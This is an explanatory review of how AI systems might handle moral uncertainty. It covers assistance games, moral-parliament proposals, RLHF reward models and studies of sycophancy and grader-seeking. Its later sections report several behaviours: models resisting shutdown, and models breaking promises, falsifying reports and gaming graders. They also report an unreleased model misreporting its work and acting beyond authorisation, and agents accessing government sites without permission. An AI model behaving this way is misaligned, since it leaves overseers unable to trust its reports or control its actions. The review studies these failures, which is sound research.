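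If there are no moral facts independent of human attitudes, it isn't obvious what a morally uncertain machine would be uncertain about. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates several doubts on which the case for deference depends: whether such facts exist, whether they hold for everyone or only relative to some point of view, and whether anyone can reliably know them.

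Suppose first that moral facts are independent of us, as mathematical facts seem to be. *Against Coercion* (2026) draws the hopeful conclusion that a machine that was a genuine moral agent would come to hold the objectively correct values, whether or not its designers wanted it to, because people and machines can prove the same theorems. But the existence of moral facts isn't enough to ensure this. A machine could work out that an action was wrong and do it anyway, unless its objective gave weight to that conclusion. And if the moral facts were unwelcome to people, a machine that followed them would have no reason to accept correction.

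People might also be poor guides to such facts. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain one reason with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped our values to help our ancestors reproduce, and true moral beliefs would not necessarily have helped them do so.

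If the most sweeping of these arguments is right, people's moral judgements may be no more reliable than chance, and waiting for them is never better than acting. Many philosophers reject it, some because the same reasoning would undermine too many other beliefs. But a machine that found it even partly convincing would defer less. Dale and Saad note that learning values through an assistance game doesn't avoid the problem, since a machine could learn people's values correctly and then abandon them after encountering such an argument. Hiding the argument from a capable machine probably wouldn't work either, because the machine could notice the omission and conclude that its designers feared the argument was sound.

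Now suppose that moral facts depend on human attitudes, as facts about etiquette do. If we had evolved differently, our attitudes would have been different and so would the facts, so evolution needn't have led us away from the truth. Moral uncertainty then becomes uncertainty about people's attitudes, and Harriet's choices are evidence again. On this view, the assistance game comes closest to being a model of moral uncertainty.

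Harriet could still be wrong. On one view of this kind, an action is right if people would approve of it after reflecting with full information. Dale and Saad imagine someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop this belief if she reflected on its evolutionary origins. She knows her present attitudes better than a machine does, but she may not be better at predicting what she would think after reflection.

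Expressivists, who think moral judgements express attitudes, need another account of moral doubt. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* proposes that to be morally uncertain is to have mixed attitudes. If so, Harriet's uncertainty about serving beef is a fact about her that Robbie can learn, and Robbie has no further answer to look for. Her choice on a particular evening would show which attitude was stronger that day.

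### Russell's answer

Russell thinks the machine doesn't need a view on any of this. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes the passage of Russell's book that describes "putting in values" as exactly the mistake to avoid. Russell wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain. They could keep a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth. He wants them to bring people the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race, and neither of these is a moral dilemma. He argues that a machine could get most real dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe.

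Almost everybody agrees about the worst outcomes, which is a good reason not to delay work on safety until moral philosophy is settled. But a machine that serves many people also needs a rule for combining their preferences. In reply to Gardels, who stressed how much cultures differ, Russell says that a machine could add up everyone's utilities. A decision that affected only Chinese people would then reflect their values, and likewise for Americans.

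Adding up utilities is a moral position, and so is leaving animals out of the sum. Robbie could be unsure about every person's utilities and still be certain that it should add them. The adding is part of its objective, so nothing anyone did could make it less certain.

Russell also tells Gardels that your right to life outweighs someone's religious belief that you should be killed, "every time". Simply adding up everyone's utility doesn't guarantee this. If your death would lower your utility by 1,000 units and raise that of 2,000 believers by one unit each, the total favours killing you. Excluding malicious preferences, as Russell cautiously suggests elsewhere, may not help, because the believers might bear you no malice. Designers would have to add a rule that protects your life, and they would themselves be morally uncertain about which rule to choose. Russell's answer therefore moves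 much of the moral uncertainty from the machine to the people who build it.

### Voting on a runaway trolley

Other researchers have tried to make the machine itself morally uncertain. In 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) summarise two of the reasons in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*: moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and a machine that follows only one of many rival theories is unlikely to have the right one.

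Bogosian's procedure combines methods that MacAskill and colleagues recommend. The machine merges the theories that share a scale, uses Borda scores for those that only rank actions, and then applies variance normalisation to all of them.

Ecoffet and Lehman were the first to test such ideas in reinforcement learning. They built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit several people. The agent can walk to a switch and divert the trolley towards a bystander, or do nothing. In some versions it can also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley. Designers fix the agent's credences in utilitarianism, which counts all harms, and in a simple deontological theory, which counts only harms the agent causes.

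The first method, Nash voting, represents each theory by a player with a limited budget of votes. At every step, the players spend votes for or against each action. The agent weights each player's votes by its credence in that player's theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each player learns to vote in the way that best serves its theory.

This failed in the simplest version of the problem, because both players spent their whole budget on the one decision. The theory with the higher credence therefore always won, however many people were on the track. When each game contained two trolley problems, the players sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people began to affect the result.

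Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version, the agent could push the man, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit $X$ people:

| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option under both theories when $X$ is large. But Nash voting almost never chose it, because the player with more votes could impose its top-ranked option.

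The second method, variance voting, sets the players' votes by variance normalisation instead of letting them choose how to vote. When $X$ is 10 and the theories have equal credence, diverting scores 0.49, doing nothing −0.21 and pushing −0.27, if we treat the problem as a single decision. In the full method, Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence in situations where more is at stake by its own standards.

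An option that nobody would choose can change the result of variance voting, as it changed Abdullah's choice of grant. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this with a button that would cause a disaster. Suppose the agent can divert a trolley towards one person or let it hit ten, and its credence in utilitarianism is 0.6. In a single decision, it diverts the trolley. Now add the button, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The agent then does nothing, even though neither theory would ever favour pressing the button. Designers could remove the button from the options here, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend this fix to more complicated cases.

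Neither method makes the agent humble in Russell's sense, because the agent never consults anyone and its experience doesn't change its credences. Ecoffet and Lehman also show that once the variances settle, variance voting is equivalent to training on one fixed, weighted reward. The trained agent would have the same reason as the coffee-fetching robot to protect its off switch, unless one of its theories happened to count against doing so.

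### What a credence measures

Szabo and colleagues illustrate fanaticism with a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. It can see a collapsed person in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that they are at home. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that slightly favours the left-hand room, and 0.01 in a deontological theory that very strongly favours the right-hand room. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness, it chooses the right-hand room. As with Nora and the slaughterhouse, a theory with very low credence determines the choice because it assigns much higher stakes.

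Szabo and colleagues think that going right is unacceptable because they treat credence as a measure of a theory's support in society. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) similarly sorts people into a few classes with different moral preferences. On this reading, a rule for moral uncertainty is a voting system, and one voter in a hundred shouldn't decide the outcome. But if a credence of 0.01 means a 1 per cent chance that going left would be a terrible wrong, it may be prudent to take that risk seriously. Designers have to say whether they mean a theory's support or its chance of being true, since popular support is at most weak evidence of truth.

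Takeshita and colleagues applied Bogosian's procedure to language. They trained three models on judgements about utilitarianism, duties and virtues, and weighted the models equally because surveyed philosophers divide almost equally among the corresponding theories. The combined output agreed to some extent with common-sense morality and was at least as appropriate as the output of existing methods. But the training data came from people without expertise in ethics, and the utilitarian part rated the well-being of only one person in each situation. The result is therefore better evidence about whether the models can be combined than about whether they represent the theories.

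### Planning without credences, and credences that move

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) replaces numerical credences with a ranking of moral theories, ties allowed, made by the people responsible for the machine. The machine evaluates each plan in hindsight from every possible outcome, then picks the plan with the lowest probability of giving reason for regret. In the paper's example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. The company would have reason to regret making the beauty product, because it would have missed the chance to save lives. It would have no such reason to regret researching the drug, even if the research failed, because the risk was worth taking at the time.

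They apply this to Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits. If each death scores −10, waiting scores −8.4 on average and stealing immediately scores −5, including the risk to Carla. A duty not to steal favours waiting. The method lets a machine plan several steps ahead without putting theft and death on one scale, but a ranking can't express 60 per cent confidence in one theory and 40 per cent in another.

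Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, keep credences but let them vary with the situation and even with the action. Their firefighting robot now has to choose between saving a patient in the right-hand room and a store of insulin in the left. A military blockade has made insulin scarce, so protecting the store could save many people, but only if the blockade continues. The robot has little time to predict whether it will, so they reduce its credence in utilitarianism when it evaluates the left room.

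This can make the robot choose an option that ranks lower under every theory. Suppose the left room scores 10 and the right room 9 under utilitarianism, they score 2 and 1 under a second theory, and the robot gives each theory a credence of one half. The right room then averages 5. If the robot cuts utilitarianism's weight to a tenth of its original value for the left room only, and rescales the weights to add up to 1, the left room averages about 2.7. The robot therefore goes right, although the left room scores higher under both theories.

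Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a hospital can have better results than another for both mild and severe cases but worse results overall, because it treats more severe cases. They conclude that methods which ignore context are too limited. But the robot is uncertain about a fact, because it can't predict the blockade. A utilitarian can already allow for this by giving the insulin a lower expected value. Lowering the credence in utilitarianism as well treats the robot's slow computer as evidence against the theory.

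### A parliament of machines

Dale and Saad want a system that can respond to debunking arguments but errs towards changing its values too little, since a wrong change could make a safe machine dangerous. They propose spreading the doubt across a parliament of AI systems with different moral and philosophical outlooks, which can act only if a large majority, or perhaps every member, agrees. People can replace members and may also have a veto. Unlike the parliament of theories that Nora could imagine, this one is meant more to prevent rash action than to find the best compromise.

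They suggest a small test. Engineers would adapt three copies of GPT-4 to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The engineers would show the copies invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The copies would then vote, as a parliament, on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

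The protection depends on members making different mistakes. If each has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument and their errors are independent, all three will accept it one time in a thousand. If they share a weakness because they are copies of one model, they could all accept it nearly one time in ten. Dale and Saad recognise the risk of groupthink and collusion and suggest having members reason and vote separately. That would stop members from persuading one another, but it wouldn't remove a weakness they already shared.

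The parliament also relies on inaction being safe, which it often isn't in combat or on a motorway. Where inaction is safe, the parliament has an advantage over Robbie's kind of deference, because a single dissenting member can stop a bad plan even if the people in charge are no better than chance at judging what is right.

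## Do the machines built so far show humility or altruism?

The systems that most plausibly show Russell's kind of humility are small ones that researchers built to test the assistance game. For years these had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which gemstones to collect in a small grid. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, raised the number to more than 10<sup>400</sup> in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like.

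### Guessing the house

The building site is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. Each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only what has happened so far. Both can move, place blocks and break them. They share a score, which rises by 1 for each correct placement or removal and falls by 1 for each wrong one.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a cell should hold a wooden plank. Placing one is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the chance were 40 per cent, placing one would be worth −0.2, and the assistant should leave the cell alone. If the person adds planks to the same wall and the chance rises to 90 per cent, placing one is worth 0.8. The assistant may therefore do best to dig the foundations first, which requires little knowledge of the house, and come back to the wall later.

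PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did not reach this level. It could build a house it knew, but when it didn't know the house, most of its early blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers made it slightly more helpful by rewarding it only for its own correct blocks and adding an incentive to place the right ones. They warned that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself. With that change, the assistant would no longer share the person's reward, so it would no longer be altruistic in Russell's sense.

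The method that worked extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero knows what each move will do. An assistant in Minecraft knows neither what the person will do next nor whether a block is correct, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both. For each cell, it gives a probability to every type of block. The assistant imagines an action, samples a likely response from the person, and updates its predictions about the house as if the person had really responded that way. It then averages the reward over the possible houses:

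$$\hat R = \sum_\theta \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $h'$ is the history of the game, including the imagined moves, so the search accounts for what the assistant expects to learn, as a solution to an assistance game should. The huge number of possible houses is manageable because the score for a block depends only on its own cell, so the network can predict each cell separately.

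Once the network was trained, the assistant did just as well without searching. But a version whose network had no memory of earlier moves contributed nothing to the house. This is good evidence that the assistant's help depends on what it learns about the house during the game.

### The model of the builder

The assistant trains with a simulated person, and the researchers tried eight models of one. Two chose nearly optimal actions, one of them with random noise, much like the noisily rational model. Both predicted real people's moves badly and built far too fast, finishing about 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for people. Assistants trained with these two were also the worst partners for the other simulated people. Models that only imitated recordings of five people predicted moves well but built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning.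 The choice of human model therefore matters in practice, as one would expect from the arguments about misspecification.

With the best simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | Actions the person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next move | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

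The second and third rows correspond to the first two stages of training a language model. The researchers left out the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assistance games beat the full method developers use to train chatbots.

The researchers also ran a study with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times in varying order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an experienced human player. Participants rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the human player 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed that when someone corrected it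 by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the other wrong ones itself.

This is humility in Russell's sense, but the conditions make it easy. The person knows exactly what she wants and never changes her mind. The test houses come from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior is unlikely to rule out the right one. Mistakes do little harm, since anyone can break a misplaced block. The assistant can't ask questions, nobody can switch it off, and it never has to choose between two people who want different houses.

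### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a chatbot in the same way, with messages in place of moves. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask what the user meant, and little reason to fool the user, because the judge would know the real task. In a programming version, the judge could run tests that neither the user nor the assistant had seen.

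Ordinary training doesn't have this effect. Suppose Harriet asks a chatbot to book "the usual place", and it assigns a 60 per cent probability to her meaning the Italian restaurant. The right booking is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, so booking the Italian restaurant without asking is worth 6 on average. If having to answer a question reduces the value to her by 1, asking first is worth 9. But developers usually have people compare single replies, and a rater who sees a completed booking next to a question may well prefer the booking, because the benefit of the question comes only in later messages.

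Two groups have tried to correct this. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi judged each reply by how the conversation went afterwards. Models trained on these judgements were about 5 per cent better than models trained on ordinary comparisons at matching their answers to what different users meant. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates several continuations of a conversation and rewards a reply for its estimated long-term effect. In a study with 201 people, its users were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and spent 10.4 per cent less time on their tasks.

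These methods borrow the assistance game's idea that a reply should serve the whole conversation. Unlike the Minecraft assistant, which keeps explicit probabilities for what the user wants in each cell, the chatbot isn't made to keep explicit probabilities for what its user wants. The methods also rely on simulated users, and partly on language models as judges. If the judge makes mistakes, the chatbot could learn to give replies that the judge rates highly but that don't serve the user.

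### One score for every answer

In the basic form of training on human feedback, the reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and predicts that people will prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

This method allows for noise in people's choices but not for uncertainty about the scores. Developers choose the single set of scores that best fits the data. If the comparisons provide little information about some kind of answer, its score may be badly wrong, and developers can't tell this from the score alone. Reinforcement learning worsens this problem because it searches for high-scoring answers, some of which score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The scores also measure approval of the text itself, and Lazarski and Fisac point out that such approval tends not to account for the text's later effects.

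One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 9, 9, 8, 9 and 1, and all give another answer a 6. The first answer has the higher average, 7.2 against 6, but a cautious developer would prefer the second because its lowest score is higher. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested such cautious rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Using them to pick the best of many generated answers almost eliminated the harm from overrated answers and improved results by up to 70 per cent.

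Reward models trained on the same data often share their mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that groups of reward models reduced this kind of exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because sometimes all of them overrated the same answers. Distributional preference learning, the method behind the finding about Borda counts, gives each answer a range of scores to show where people's judgements conflict. Its developers used it to make a chatbot harder to trick into harmful answers.

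All of this uncertainty is in the reward model, which developers normally set aside after training. The chatbot that people talk to has learned one way of behaving. It can still be unsure what a user means and revise its guess when she explains, because its training data contain many examples of people doing this. So a chatbot can act like Robbie within a conversation even though nobody gave it an uncertain objective, but tests are needed to show whether it does.

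### Do chatbots ask, and do they know when a moral question is hard?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations between people with conversations between people and chatbots. The chatbots were a third as likely as people to start a clarification and a sixteenth as likely to follow up with a request for more information. When the two sides failed to establish what they meant early on, the conversation was more likely to break down later. Developers have since replaced those chatbots, so the exact ratios may be out of date, but one would expect chatbots trained on single replies to clarify and follow up less than people do.

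Moral confidence is harder to test. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, but there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check a model against. Researchers can test only whether a model is less confident on questions that divide people, and whether its answers stay the same when the wording changes.

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models 687 easy scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 hard ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. They phrased each question in several ways. Most models chose the commonsense action in the easy scenarios and were uncertain in the hard ones. But some models changed their answers when the wording changed, and a few had clear preferences even in the hard ones.

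*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a more worrying instability. Most of the models tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the researchers changed the question from "Should I do it?" to "Should I refrain?". People didn't show this bias. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. An unsure adviser might reasonably lean towards inaction, but a bias towards the word "no" isn't a sign of moral doubt.

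The same study found that the models were more altruistic than people in problems that set self-interest against the common good. This is altruism in the everyday sense, and the models were only giving advice, with nothing at stake for themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model gives weight to its own continuation when it acts. In some tests, frontier models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, usually to finish a task.

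### Approval and interests

A machine may defer to people without being humble. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants factual questions and then challenged their answers with "Are you sure?" One model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Another model's accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent when users suggested a wrong answer at the start.

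Robbie would treat an objection as evidence, but would give it little weight if the person probably didn't know the answer. An assistant that gives up a correct answer whenever it is challenged isn't weighing evidence. Sharma and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data, in which agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answers people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake above a correct one.

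In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company attributed the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Sycophantic models can do harm beyond getting facts wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

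These people approved of something that was probably against their interests. A machine that tries to win their approval will flatter them, and each grateful user gives its developers another reason to keep it that way. Russell's first principle concerns how people would want their lives to go, so a machine that followed it would sometimes have to say something unwelcome. It would also have to predict which unwelcome remarks people would later be glad to have heard, and nobody can check most of those predictions.

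### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to seek approval from automated graders as well as from users. Developers increasingly train models with these graders, which include programs that run tests on a model's code. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that tries to do what its developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart by making models believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted.

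They generated thousands of documents, such as fake news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. They then trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference, so the copies had no example to imitate. If the code style changes with the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

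The experiments need to state conflicting preferences for the two parties, because a model told only one party's preference may assume the other shares it. In early experiments that described only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. A model that serves users could likewise adopt the grader's style because it assumes users share the grader's taste.

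The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability-focused training run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, against the company's leadership and against a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later versions weren't just more responsive to whatever they had read.

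Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

In the first column, the documents described leaders who wanted honesty, and in the second, leaders who wanted the task finished. Changing the belief about what the leaders wanted roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

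Anyone who tested the two versions only in the second condition would have judged the late one more honest than the early one. Its honesty depended on what it predicted would earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that developers have no assurance of how such a model will behave when there is no grader, or when the grader is easy to fool.

Like Robbie, the late version uses evidence to work out what somebody wants, rather than starting with a fixed idea of the right code or the right thing to say, and it changes its behaviour when the evidence changes. But Robbie is uncertain about Harriet's payoff, while this model acts as though its task were to discover the grader's verdict. Being uncertain and willing to learn doesn't make a machine serve people if it is learning about the wrong thing.

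The study covers only one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions of o3 that the public never used. Training on fake documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method did pass a useful check on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. After that training, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one choice of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

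Newer models also show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Developers therefore can't rely on what a model writes to find out whether it is acting to satisfy a grader, although a model can be aware of a grader without doing so.

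### A model that pushed ahead

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less consistently honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). She said it also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

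The second failing resembles a move in the off-switch game, where Robbie can act immediately instead of proposing the action and waiting. The first failing makes waiting less useful, because people can't correct what they don't know about. The model was also better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. Jain said that it had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

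A machine of Russell's kind would also skip some questions, but only when asking would trouble the user more than the answer was worth. OpenAI has disclosed nothing to suggest that GPT-6.1 Astra skipped questions on this basis. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behaviour without any such weighing.

The decision, which Russell welcomed, is better evidence of the company's caution than of humility in its models. OpenAI had reason to be cautious. Beaumont reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

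### What developers ask of their models

A month later, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to what people intend, limiting harm, honesty and openness, supporting human agency, and care. The company wants models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

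Much of this resembles Russell's principles. Models should look past the literal words of a request to what the person is trying to achieve. Under new guidance, they should treat conversations, memories and other context as evidence of people's intentions and preferences, much as Robbie treats Harriet's behaviour. Valuing human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which recalls Russell's machine that sometimes declines to tie your shoelaces.

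The main difference is whom the machine serves. Russell's machine would count everybody's preferences. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, written before the October revision, says that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

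This makes the model more like a loyal Robbie with house rules than an impartial one. Limits on harm protect other people, as does the value of care, which covers everyone the model's actions affect. But the model doesn't add other people's preferences to the user's in a common sum. This avoids having to compare different people's scales. It also limits the model's uncertainty to what people intend within the rules. If OpenAI has drawn a boundary in the wrong place, the model isn't supposed to discover this from people's behaviour and move it.

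Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, deals with moral doubt more directly. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to treat ethical questions as open, like unsolved questions in science, and to spread its confidence over competing views without committing to one framework. Anthropic leaves the weighing to Claude's judgement, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman fixed their agents' credences in each theory.

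Anthropic departs from Russell's reasoning about correction. Robbie defers less as it becomes more confident, whereas Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight even when Claude is confident that it is right. Claude may object, or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction. Anthropic argues that training is imperfect and could give a model bad values without the model noticing. This approach is an answer to the problem of fully updated deference, and it is closer to the proposals that put the command first than to the assistance game.

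Anthropic also treats whether Claude has interests that matter morally as an open question, while Russell's definition of an altruistic machine assumes that the machine has none. A developer who takes the question seriously can't settle it by telling the machine to give its own welfare no weight.

Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was looking for training methods to help them absorb its principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions line by line, thinks the new one is much like the old in both philosophy and practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he also complains that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons. If so, a model that learned from them could give every expected answer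 without learning which value should take priority when two conflict.

Højmark's method is one way to test whether a model has absorbed a document like the Model Spec. Researchers could make the model believe that the grader rewards one thing and the Spec requires another, then see which it follows. Højmark and colleagues name the Spec as an influence they didn't measure, and it might be stronger than the grader.
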